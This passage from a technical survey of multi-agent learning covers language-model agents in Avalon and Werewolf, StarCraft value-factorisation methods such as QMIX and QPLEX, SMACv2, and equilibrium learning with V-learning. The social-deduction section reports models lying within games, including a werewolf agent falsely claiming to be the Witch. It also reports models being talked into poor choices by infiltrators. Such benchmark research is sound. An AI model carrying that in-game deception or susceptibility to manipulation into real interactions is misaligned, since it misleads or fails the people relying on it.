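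Carminati and colleagues use the following game to prove that team games with public talk are computationally hard to solve. Two teammates each receive a random point in a network and choose one of two sides. They score if their points are linked and they choose different sides, but suffer a large penalty if they receive the same point but choose different sides. The opponent wins a large reward for guessing their points, so any informative public message does more harm than good. The teammates must therefore agree beforehand how to divide the network so that as many links as possible cross between the sides, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

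It is unclear whether a computer can always find the value with public talk in finite time, because the conversation can be arbitrarily long. Public talk is the usual situation for people around a table, who cannot realistically run cryptographic protocols. The private-talk problem is also open when a single adversary controls half the group or more.

### Language models at the table

Early Avalon programs played without using natural language. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) introduced DeepRole, which combined counterfactual regret minimisation with neural networks trained by self-play. It outperformed other programs in five-player Avalon.

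*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) presents GRAIL, an agent with two components. A probabilistic model estimates who the infiltrators are from missions and votes, using patterns from more than 100,000 recorded games and the rule that there are exactly two infiltrators. A language model reads the discussion, judges whether each player now seems more or less suspicious, and writes GRAIL's messages. GRAIL approves a team only if every member is more likely to be loyal than not.

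Some language models had difficulty keeping track of such constraints. Suppose two of five players are infiltrators, and two missions fail, the first by Cara and Dan and the second by Ella and Otto. Each pair must contain one infiltrator, so Petra, the fifth player, is loyal. Smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to make this deduction in a similar puzzle.

The table shows how often four loyal agents beat two infiltrators in the six-player game without special roles, with 20 games per pairing. ReCon is an earlier agent that prompts a language model several times per turn.

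| Loyal team | Against ReCon | Against DeepSeek-R1 | Against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| ReCon | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 5% | 25% | 50% |

No strategy can guarantee winning more than 33.3% of games in this version, even with private channels. Ideal infiltrators could hold GRAIL to that rate, so its higher scores show that the infiltrators it faced played badly.

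Rahimirad and colleagues also tested teams of three agents and one human against two human infiltrators. The participants were novices and did not know that AI agents were playing. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games (67%), while teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27%). With so few games, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Against other agents, GRAIL usually identified the infiltrators confidently by the third round with discussion and by the fourth or fifth without it. Discussion helped more against people, but GRAIL was still less certain than it was against agents because people deceived it better.

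Conversation also gave infiltrators a way to manipulate loyal agents. A 405-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama won less often than a 70-billion-parameter version, apparently because it agreed when infiltrators asked to join missions.

Newer work has found similar difficulties. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 as the opponent in Avalon, reports that language models often struggle to keep their beliefs consistent between rounds. But evidence accumulates as the game goes on, and in *AVCORP* (2026) a small model's 0-to-1 score for identifying infiltrators rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.67 in the fifth, although only six games lasted that long.

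### Learning to read and persuade

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Avalon and on Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify and vote out hidden werewolves. Rewarding a model only for winning worked poorly, because the final result gives little information about which of many statements and votes helped. When the researchers instead rewarded one model for identifying players' teams from Avalon transcripts, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%.

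The Assassin, the infiltrator who names Merlin, was the only Avalon role that clearly improved when the reward depended only on winning. The trained Assassin often gave short, agreeable replies during the missions and relied on the final guess.

Trying to persuade others can backfire when a player is bad at judging whom to suspect. One untrained model won 21% of its Werewolf games as a villager. Prompting it to plan how to influence other players lowered this to 12%, but prompting it to both plan its influence and track hidden roles raised it to 34%.

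Zhang and colleagues then trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for both skills. In six-player Werewolf, that side's win rate against pretrained models rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. However, these opponents had not adapted to the trained team's habits, whereas a hidden-role equilibrium assumes that infiltrators know the loyal team's strategy and can imitate it. The result therefore does not show what win rate the trained team could guarantee.

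Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Google DeepMind's public Werewolf tournament in early 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that both models could spot players whose votes contradicted their public claims.

Hidden opponents can also give themselves away in open conversation. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a game in which a werewolf played by the model Kimi-K2 mentioned whom the werewolves had attacked overnight. Only the werewolves and the Witch, a villager who can save the victim, could have known this. When challenged, the model claimed to be the Witch, which protected it for a while. In another game, two werewolves defended each other so consistently that the villagers identified both.

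## StarCraft battles: a separate controller for each unit

Each unit in a StarCraft battle can tell allies from enemies, but it sees only its surroundings and cannot exchange messages with other units. In Avalon, by contrast, the loyal players can talk but do not know whom to trust.

In StarCraft II, a player normally builds a base and commands a whole army. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the battles and gives each unit in one army its own controller. The game's built-in script controls the other army.

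A unit sees everything within a distance of nine and can shoot at enemies within six. It cannot tell a dead teammate from one that is too far away to see. The team earns points for damage, for each enemy killed and above all for winning. The researchers switched off the units' automatic return fire, so the agents have to learn to shoot back.

The best target for one unit often depends on what the others choose at the same moment. Units that shoot at the same enemy kill it sooner, which reduces the damage they take. But if four shots are enough to kill it, a fifth is wasted.

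### The size of the largest battle

In the largest battle, 27 marines fight 30. Each marine has 36 actions: move in one of four directions, attack one of the 30 enemies, stop, or do nothing, which is the only option for a dead unit. The team therefore has 36^27 joint actions, or about 10^42. Fewer are available at any moment, because marines can attack only enemies in range. With no enemy in range, 27 living marines can still each move in four directions or stop, which gives 5^27 joint actions, or about 7 × 10^18.

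If each marine's controller could rate that marine's 36 actions separately, the team would need only 27 × 36 = 972 evaluations. But it is difficult to find separate ratings that lead to a good joint action.

Q-learning requires finding the best joint action during training as well as in battle. Each update compares the current estimate with the reward just received plus the value of the best joint action in the next state. A program that had to search all 10^42 joint actions could not complete even one update.

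### Training together and fighting apart

Most SMAC methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator, where the program can use the position and health of every unit on the map. In battle, each unit acts through its own network, which receives only what that unit has seen and done. Planning for the tiger problem followed the same pattern. The units can share one network during training, as in the light-switch riddle, with each unit's number as an extra input.

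The simplest method, independent Q-learning, makes little use of central training. Each unit learns its own values from the team's reward and treats its teammates as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing as the teammates learn, so the method may never converge. A single network could instead learn the value of every joint action, but the team would still have to search for the best one.

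### Coordination graphs

An older approach assumes that each unit's choice directly affects only a few others. Guestrin and colleagues (2002) represented these links in a coordination graph, as Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues explain in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The value of a joint action is then a sum of terms that each depend on the actions of a small group of units.

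Suppose Cara, Dan and Ella each control a unit and can attack enemy X or enemy Y. The team's value is the sum of one term for Cara and Dan and another for Dan and Ella.

| Pair | Both attack X | Both attack Y | Different targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara and Dan | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Dan and Ella | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A method called variable elimination finds the best joint action by removing one unit at a time:

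1. Work out Cara's best reply to each of Dan's choices. She should always match him, which is worth 5 if he attacks X and 4 if he attacks Y. These two numbers now replace Cara.
2. Do the same for Ella. Her best replies are worth 1 if Dan attacks X and 3 if he attacks Y.
3. Compare Dan's options. X is worth 5 + 1 = 6 and Y is worth 4 + 3 = 7, so he attacks Y, and Cara and Ella do the same.

This saves little with three units but much more with 27. If the marines formed a chain in which each affected only its neighbours, the method would compare 36² = 1,296 pairs of actions for each of the 26 links, or 33,696 pairs in total.

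The saving shrinks as more marines are linked. Removing a marine with four neighbours requires comparing 36^5 combinations, about 60 million, and the resulting table links those four neighbours to each other. If every marine is linked to every other, the saving disappears and the method has to consider all 36^27 joint actions.

Somebody also has to specify the graph, which can require detailed knowledge of the task. To find their joint action, the units must exchange numbers during the battle, which SMAC does not allow. Value factorisation avoids this exchange by removing all the links.

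### Adding and mixing individual values

Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimate the value of a joint action as a sum of one number per unit:

Q_total = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

The program compares only the total with the team's rewards, and backpropagation then corrects every unit's network. To find the best joint action, each unit picks the action with the highest number from its own network.

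QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a mixing network that can combine the units' numbers in more complicated ways. The only restriction is that raising one unit's number must never lower the total, which the mixing network guarantees by having no negative weights. Another network sets these weights from the full state of the battle, so the same numbers can produce different totals in different situations. After training, the units no longer need the mixing network.

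This restriction, called monotonicity, is enough to make separate choices work. From any joint action, switching one unit to the action with its highest number cannot lower the total. After every unit has switched, the total is at least as high as at the start, so no joint action beats the one made up of individual best choices. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) named this property the individual-global-max condition (IGM) in *QTRAN*. Sums and monotonic mixing both satisfy it, but so do many other ways of combining values.

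A small game from Rashid and colleagues shows what mixing adds. Cara and Dan score 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The closest approximation using a sum of individual values gives these outcomes 6.5, 2.5 and −1.5. The best joint action still ranks first, but its value is too low. This matters if Cara must first choose between this game and another that always gives a score of 7. VDN learned to choose the 7, while QMIX learned the correct value of the first game and scored 8.

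The table shows the percentage of battles won in Samvelyan and colleagues' tests. The last column is for a simple rule in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies.

| Battle | Joint actions | Separate evaluations | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 4,900 | 140 | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| 5 mixed units against 5 | 161,051 | 55 | 75 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
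| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 729 million | 180 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 mixed units against 8 | 1.5 billion | 112 | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 2 trillion | 170 | 34 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 10^42 | 972 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |

The number of joint actions is a poor guide to how hard a battle is. Two colossi have only 4,900 joint actions, but they won less often than ten marines, which have 2 trillion. In another battle, six zealots have to block a narrow passage together so that the zerglings cannot surround them, and the agents almost never discovered this tactic.

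### A table that defeats sums and mixing

Son and colleagues designed a one-shot game to show where both methods fail. Cara and Dan each choose A, B or C.

| | Dan: A | Dan: B | Dan: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cara: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Cara: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cara: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

They should both choose A. Each could give A a 1 and the other actions a 0, which would lead to this choice, but it is difficult to learn such individual numbers from the payoffs.

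During training, the agents try all nine combinations equally often. Cara's action A then averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while B and C each average −4. The sum that best fits the table is −6.22 when both agents choose A, −4.89 when only one does and −3.56 when neither does, so the best joint action gets the lowest value. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on this game, one agent chose C and the other B, and they scored 0.

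Monotonic mixing cannot reproduce the table either, because it requires Cara's actions to rank in the same order whatever Dan does. A is her best action if Dan also chooses A and her worst if he doesn't. In the experiment, QMIX learned a value of about −8 for all five combinations that include A, which is the average of 8 and four −12s. It learned values near 0 for the other four, so its agents also avoided A.

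A better monotonic fit exists for this table. It assigns 8 to both agents choosing A and −6 to every other pair of actions. Its total squared error is 288, compared with 320 for values of −8 and 0. Both agents would choose A under this fit, so QMIX failed here partly because training did not find it.

*QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses a harder table, which gives a reward of 6 instead of 0 when both agents choose B or both choose C. For this table, the best monotonic fit that ranks A highest has an error of 486, while one that ranks A lower has an error of only 344, so even perfect training would lead QMIX away from the best joint action.

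The same problem arises in longer tasks. In a hunting game from Son and colleagues, predators earn a point if at least two of them catch the prey at once, but are penalized if one catches it alone. When there were four predators and the penalty was large enough, those trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey.

Some remedies keep the individual values but change how the agents learn them. Rashid and colleagues describe a rule by Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) in which each agent ignores any result that would lower its estimate. In the table, Cara would remember that A once earned 8 and keep choosing it. The rule provably works if the environment has no randomness and only one joint action is best, but in other environments an agent may mistake a lucky result for a good action.

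Another remedy, MAVEN, gives all the agents the same random signal at the start of each battle. This lets them explore a coordinated plan, much as the poker colluders did by drawing an envelope.

### QTRAN and QPLEX

QTRAN trains an additional network that estimates the value of any joint action, without restrictions. The agents still choose using individual numbers, whose sum has to meet two conditions:

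- For the joint action made up of the individual best choices, the sum equals the joint network's estimate.
- For every other joint action, the sum is at least as high as the estimate.

These conditions are enough to make the separate choices optimal. The individual best choices give the highest possible sum, and the estimate for any other joint action is no higher than its own sum, so no other joint action has a higher estimate. When the agents see different things, QTRAN also adds a correction that depends on their combined observations but not on their actions.

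In the 3 × 3 game, QTRAN learned values for action A of 3.84 for one agent and 4.16 for the other, which add up to the correct value of 8. In some cases where only one agent chose A, the sum was about 6 instead of −12, but this did no harm because QTRAN allows overestimates below 8.

Checking both conditions exactly would require a linear program that covers every joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of units. QTRAN instead adds a penalty to the training error whenever a sampled joint action breaks a condition. This makes training feasible but removes the guarantee. Samvelyan and colleagues tried QTRAN on three of the easiest battles and found that it learned much more slowly than VDN and QMIX in one and never did well in another.

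*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that QTRAN's proofs are often misread. They show that the method satisfies IGM, but not that it can represent every set of values that satisfies IGM.

QPLEX builds the condition into the network. It works with advantages, which measure how much worse an action is than the best one. An agent's best action has an advantage of 0, and its other actions have negative advantages. The value of a joint action is then

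Q_total = V + w_1A_1 + w_2A_2 + … + w_nA_n

where V is the value of the best joint action, A_i is agent i's advantage and every weight w_i is positive. If all the agents choose their best actions, the total is V. Any other choice subtracts something, so the individual best choices always form the best joint action.

QPLEX can reproduce the 3 × 3 table exactly because its weights can depend on the whole joint action. For example, V can be 8, with actions B and C each having an advantage of −1 for both agents. If Cara chooses A and Dan chooses B, a weight of 20 on Dan's advantage gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both choose B, weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0.

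However, the weights are now as complicated as the original table. Wang and colleagues found that a larger weighting network fitted the harder table faster, but they used a small one for StarCraft because large ones were difficult to train. Even so, QPLEX's average win rate across 17 battles was at least ten percentage points higher than the other methods'. QTRAN did worst, although it had solved the small games.

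In all these methods, a unit may also rank its actions wrongly if the best one depends on something it cannot see. Rashid and colleagues note that QMIX may then be unable to represent the true values, even if it could do so for units that saw everything.

### Learning the choices directly

A team can also learn its policy without ranking joint actions or searching for the best one. Each unit's network gives a probability for each of that unit's actions, and training raises the probability of actions that led to better results than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also limits how much each update can change the policy. For 27 marines, the networks produce 972 probabilities per step.

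The best-known early success of this approach was OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a copy of the same network controlled each hero. An action had several parts, such as what to do and which unit to target, with up to 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. Most of these were usually unavailable or invalid, so a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions on average. Five heroes therefore had roughly 10^19 to 10^24 joint actions.

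OpenAI Five defeated the world champions, as Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) note in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. This showed that choosing actions separately could work despite an enormous number of joint actions. It is weaker evidence about limited communication, because the five copies received nearly the same information. Only a few inputs, such as the terrain near the hero, differed between copies.

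Yu and colleagues used a desktop computer with one graphics card to test whether PPO would also work for cooperating teams. Their version, MAPPO, later trained the football teams described in the section on poker. Its critic sees the full state during training, while the critic in independent PPO (IPPO) sees only what one unit sees. The table gives median win percentages after up to 10 million training steps.

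| Battle | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 100 | 98.4 | 92.2 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 95.3 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 100 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |

QMIX had won only 1% of the six-zealot battles in 2019, so much of the difference between published results comes from tuning and length of training. Value-based methods can also do well in the largest battle. RODE, which assigns roles to the units, won it 96.8% of the time.

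IPPO's results are more surprising, because its units learn without any estimate of joint values. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that IPPO could match or beat the leading joint methods. The paper suggests that PPO copes well with an environment that changes as teammates learn. The full view helped the critic most in the battle with 27 marines.

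Agents that learn probabilities still face the trap in the 3 × 3 table. If Dan chooses A with probability p, Cara averages 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 from A and −12p from B, so A is better than B only if p is above 3/8. If both agents start by choosing at random, p is 1/3, so each learns to choose A less often, which makes A worse for the other.

### Choosing in sequence

The trap disappears if Dan can see Cara's choice before he makes his own. He soon learns to answer A with A, because that earns 8 and any other answer earns −12. If Cara still tries A occasionally, she then discovers that it leads to 8.

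Each of the 27 marines would choose among 36 actions after seeing the earlier marines' choices. The team still needs only 972 evaluations, but the marines must make them one after another instead of all at once. The last marine's choice can depend on 36^26 combinations of earlier actions, so its network has to generalise from a tiny sample of them.

*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) compared 220 combinations of learning algorithms, action types and ways to split up a joint action, in four small environments. Choosing the parts of an action in sequence gave the best results overall but took more computation. Separate outputs from one shared network gave the best balance between performance and computing time. Two new versions of PPO, which add or mix the parts' values, beat all the other versions. QPLEX-style mixing brought no improvement in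 simple settings.

Most of these tests had one controller that saw everything and split its own action into parts. This approach does not transfer directly to StarCraft units, because they act simultaneously and cannot see what their teammates have chosen. If they all had the same information, each could work out its teammates' choices, but they see different parts of the battle. The tiger-problem planner that considers one agent at a time avoids this difficulty because it fixes every agent's instructions before play begins.

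### Why SMACv2 replaced the first benchmark

By 2022, the leading methods won nearly every battle in most SMAC scenarios. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) showed in *SMACv2* that many of these victories required hardly any reaction to events. They trained controllers that received only their unit's ID number and the number of steps elapsed. Without information about enemies or teammates, these controllers could learn only a fixed schedule of actions.

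In several battles, including both of the evenly matched ones in the first table, the blind units did as well as units that could see. They won less often in the battle of 27 marines against 30, but still had a high win rate. They failed to learn a good policy in only four scenarios.

The blind units succeeded because each scenario always began with the same units in the same places and then unfolded in much the same way. A team could therefore plan all its actions in advance and lose little by being unable to communicate. Many SMAC battles thus tested whether a program could find one good sequence of joint actions among a huge number of possibilities, but barely tested how units with different information coordinate.

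SMACv2 makes three changes. It chooses unit types at random before each battle, places the units at random, and gives each type its real sight and attack range, except for a minimum attack range. In some battles the enemies start on the opposite side of the map, and in others they surround the team. The blind units could not learn a good policy in any of the new scenarios.

Ellis and colleagues trained several methods for 10 million steps. QMIX and MAPPO won about half of the battles between equal armies, but very few when 20 units faced 23. QMIX usually did at least as well as MAPPO, but it needed more memory, and MAPPO was still improving in some battles when training ended. IPPO performed almost identically to MAPPO, so giving the critic the full state added little. QPLEX did worse than QMIX in several scenarios, especially with 20 units on each side, so its ability to represent more kinds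 of value may not help in practice.

Larger equal armies were not noticeably harder to control. If each unit has one attack action per enemy, as in SMAC, going from five units a side to 20 raises the number of joint actions from 161,051 to about 2 × 10^28. Choosing each unit's action separately evidently kept that growth from making control noticeably harder. Adding a few extra enemies raised the difficulty much more than enlarging both armies equally.

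Ellis and colleagues also designed a test of limited information, with six units against five. The first unit to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range, but its teammates may never see that enemy, even when it is close. They also no longer get a list of possible attacks. To attack together, they have to infer where the enemy is from what their teammate does.

QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of these battles when every unit could see every enemy in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates when only the first unit could. Giving each teammate a 50% chance of seeing the enemy helped very little. This gap measures the effect of missing information much more directly than the original scenarios did. The learned messages in the light-switch section are meant to close this kind of gap.

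### Factorisation in 2025 and 2026

Recent work again addresses how one unit's mistakes can spoil what its teammates learn. Suppose 26 marines act well and one acts badly. The value of the joint action falls, and a method that trains every marine on that value makes the 26 good actions less likely too. A critic that adds up individual values can judge each marine separately, but in many situations a sum cannot represent the value of the joint action.

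Wang, Deng and Ren (2025), in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition*, try to avoid both problems. Their program samples a batch of joint actions from the current policies, ranks them with a QMIX-style critic and keeps only the best. It then makes those actions more likely for every unit. The program discards a joint action that one marine has spoiled, so that action doesn't penalize the other units.

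In the 3 × 3 game, this would push Cara and Dan towards choosing A together if the critic correctly estimated the value of that joint choice as 8. A monotonic critic may get this value wrong, as QMIX's failure showed. The method beat earlier ones in several StarCraft battles, particularly the harder ones, but these battles were from the original SMAC.

A team must also try a good joint action before it can learn the action's value. Researchers often give agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but the bonus can distract them from the task. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) let the bonus guide a unit only while the team's performance on the task isn't suffering. Because there are too many joint situations, they measure novelty separately for each unit, by how long the unit would take to reach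 a situation from places it has already visited in the same episode. The method outperformed strong alternatives on SMAX, a StarCraft-like benchmark, and on two other sets of cooperative tasks.

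## Learning a team's strategy without trying every joint action

Value factorisation let StarCraft units choose good joint actions after trying only a tiny share of them, but it works only when the payoffs have a suitable structure. Otherwise, a team may have to try most of its joint actions or settle for one that isn't the best.

### Why blind search takes 500,000 tries

Suppose six agents have ten actions each and know nothing about the payoffs. One of their million joint actions scores 1 and the rest score 0. If every joint action is equally likely to be the one that scores 1, a failed try rules out only that joint action. A team that never repeats a joint action therefore needs about 500,000 tries on average, whatever order it uses. It needs 900,000 tries for a 90% chance of success, and a seventh agent with ten actions would multiply both numbers by ten.

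Free communication doesn't lower these numbers, because the agents have nothing to tell each other except which joint actions have failed. Without a way to coordinate, they may need more tries. If each chooses at random on every try, they repeat some failures and need a million tries on average.

A team can need far fewer tries when its score has a simple structure. Suppose each of six agents has ten actions, one of them right, and the team scores a point for every agent that plays its right action. The team can start with any joint action and change one agent's action at a time, so it needs at most 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 tries.

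An algorithm that can't rely on any structure in the game can avoid trying all million joint actions only by settling for less than the best one. The usual goal is then a Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which no agent can gain by changing its own action alone. In the game with one winning joint action, this goal is easy to meet. There are only 6 × 9 = 54 joint actions from which one agent could win by switching. The other 999,946 are all Nash equilibria, and only one of them scores anything.

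### Coarse correlated equilibrium

In a Markov game, all the agents see the current state and act simultaneously. Their joint action determines the rewards and the probability of each next state. The agents may have different rewards, and a team is the special case where their rewards are always identical. Because every agent sees the state, these games lack the private observations that made the tiger problem so hard.

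A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint plan, which may use shared randomness, that no agent would gain by abandoning in advance. Let V_i(π) be agent i's average total reward under the plan π. The plan is a CCE to within an error ε if, for every agent i and every strategy σ that ignores the shared randomness,

V_i(σ, π_−i) ≤ V_i(π) + ε

where π_−i is what the other agents do under the plan.

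In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), an agent has to decide whether to abandon the plan before it learns its own part. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, because the agent may also decide after learning its part, as Cara could in the game of daring and giving way. A Nash equilibrium requires the agents to randomise separately. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE.

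In a one-shot game, agents can reach an approximate CCE by each keeping their own regret low. Suppose Cara and Dan have played 1,000 rounds. They can then use shared randomness to pick one of those rounds and repeat the actions they took in it. This plan's average score is their average score over the 1,000 rounds. Cara's regret per round for an action is how much she would gain on average by always playing that action instead of following the plan. If neither player's regret per round exceeds 0.01, the plan is a CCE to within 0.01.

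According to *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025), this error shrinks under standard methods in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Each agent needs to compare only its own actions, so it never has to list the joint actions.

### V-learning step by step

Markov games are harder because an action's value also depends on later rewards, which change as all the agents learn. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) solved this by giving each agent a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and receives only that action's reward. The kind used here keeps regret low even if the rewards change arbitrarily.

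Suppose an episode lasts H steps and each step's reward is between 0 and 1. For every state and step, each agent stores an estimate V of the reward still to come, a count of visits and a probability for each of its own actions. It starts with the highest possible V and equal probabilities. At each step, it does the following:

1. It draws an action from its probabilities, receives a reward r and sees the next state.
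2. It adds one to the count for the state it was in. Call the new count t.
3. It moves V for that state towards r + V(next state) + a bonus. The new result gets a weight of (H + 1)/(H + t) and the old estimate gets the rest. If V exceeds the highest reward still possible, the agent lowers it to that limit.
4. It reports a loss of (H − r − V(next state))/H to the bandit algorithm for that state and step, which then adjusts the action probabilities.

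The bonus keeps the estimates optimistic and shrinks with the number of visits. Recent visits get more weight because earlier ones used poorer estimates of what would follow. With ten steps per episode, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 11/110 = 0.1, while a plain average would give it 0.01.

Q-learning would store a value for every joint action. With six agents and ten actions each, that is a million values for each state and step. A V-learning agent stores one value and ten probabilities for each state and step, and does not need to observe the other agents' actions.

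To play the resulting plan, the agents first pick a past episode using a shared random seed. At each step, they pick a visit to the current state from before that episode, again favouring recent visits. Each agent draws an action from the probabilities it used on that visit, and they all continue from the episode in which the visit took place. Because they see the same states and use the same seed, they always pick the same visits, so they need to communicate only once, before play, to share the seed.

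This requires the agents to keep their old probabilities. The space needed grows with the sum of their action counts instead of the product, but it also grows with the number of training episodes, so for a small team, a table of joint actions may take less space.

### The curse of multiagents

An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to reach a given accuracy. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which Jin and colleagues call the "curse of multiagents." This growth increased the sample complexity of earlier methods.

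Jin and colleagues prove that V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) to within ε in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states, and A is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. The best earlier guarantee was about H⁴S²/ε² episodes multiplied by the number of joint actions. All the agents learn from the same episodes, so the new bound depends on the agent with the most actions.

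The table compares the two bounds for ten steps, ten states, ten actions per agent and an error of 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Agents | Joint actions | V-learning, episodes | Earlier guarantee, episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10^9 | 10^10 |
| 6 | 1 million | 10^9 | 10^14 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10^9 | 10^18 |

A billion episodes is still a lot for such a small game. Any algorithm needs at least about H³SA/ε² episodes, which is 10 million here, so a better algorithm could reduce the number by a factor of at most H² = 100. For a correlated equilibrium, the V-learning bound contains A² instead of A.

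### What the weaker goal is worth to a team

Suppose Cara and Dan score 1 if both choose A, 0.01 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because if either switched alone, they would score 0. It is therefore a CCE, but its score is only 1% of the team's best. Lowering the score for B can make this percentage as small as we like.

Agents that begin by choosing at random would probably avoid this trap, because A then yields 0.5 on average and B only 0.005. They would still fall into the one in the 3 × 3 table from the StarCraft section, where the best action looks worst to each agent while the other chooses at random.

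In the six-agent game with one winner, the V-learning bound is about 10/0.1² = 1,000 tries, compared with 500,000 for blind search. The two bounds are consistent because the CCE that V-learning finds will almost certainly be worth nothing. Any plan worth at least 1/2 must use the winning joint action at least half the time, so no algorithm can reliably learn such a plan without finding that action.

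Knowing the payoffs doesn't always help either. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) proves that finding any CCE with a higher total payoff than the worst one is NP-hard in games with many players and a short description, such as a formula for the payoffs. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) explains that the proof starts from games in which the best joint action is hard to find and modifies them so that one known joint action is a Nash equilibrium with the lowest total payoff of any CCE. An algorithm can always return that equilibrium, but to find a CCE with a higher total payoff it must solve the original hard problem.

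This result allows players to have different payoffs, so it doesn't show that every team problem is hard. The 2015 paper also gives an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal correlated equilibrium in aggregative games, where each player is affected only by a summary of everyone's actions, such as total traffic on a road.

A team without an opponent can also learn a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't need the shared seed. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) proves this for Markov potential games, which include teams with identical rewards, and its bound depends only mildly on the number of players. But both players choosing B is already a Nash equilibrium, so this stricter goal doesn't guarantee a better result.

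### A team facing one opponent

In an adversarial team Markov game, teammates with identical rewards face one opponent who loses whatever they gain. The game continues forever, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The game is a two-player zero-sum game when the team has one player, and purely cooperative when the opponent has only one action.

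*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) extended the one-shot method from the matching pennies section to these games. Each teammate has a probability for each of their own actions in every state. As before, each round of the algorithm, IPGmax, finds the opponent's best response and then shifts all the teammates' probabilities slightly. Finding the best response is now an ordinary single-agent problem with changing states. After many rounds, IPGmax picks one round at random and uses the team's policies from it. It solves a linear program only once, at the end, to find the opponent's policy.

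Matching pennies shows why the linear program is necessary. If Cara and Dan both flip fair coins, every strategy is a best response for Otto, including always showing heads. But if Otto always shows heads, Cara can raise the team's score from 1/4 to 1/2 by doing the same. The linear program instead has Otto flip a fair coin, so Cara can't raise the score by changing her strategy.

IPGmax adjusts each teammate's probabilities separately, so six teammates with ten actions each have 60 probabilities per state instead of one for each of a million joint actions. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and the total number of actions across all players.

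The number of rounds is polynomial but can still be enormous, because its formula contains the fourth power of the players' total number of actions. For six teammates and an opponent with ten actions each, this is 70⁴, or about 24 million, which is more than the 10 million joint actions of all seven players. With twelve teammates, it is about 286 million, compared with 10 trillion joint actions. The formula's other factors are even larger. With two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives more than 10^28 rounds for the team of six. That many rounds are always enough, but a particular game may need far fewer.

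Like the one-shot method, IPGmax can stop wherever no small change helps, so it does not generally find the TME. A Markov game with a single state is essentially a one-shot game played repeatedly, so the hardness results for one-shot games, including CLS-completeness, limit any algorithm for Markov games too.

### Learning against the opponent from experience

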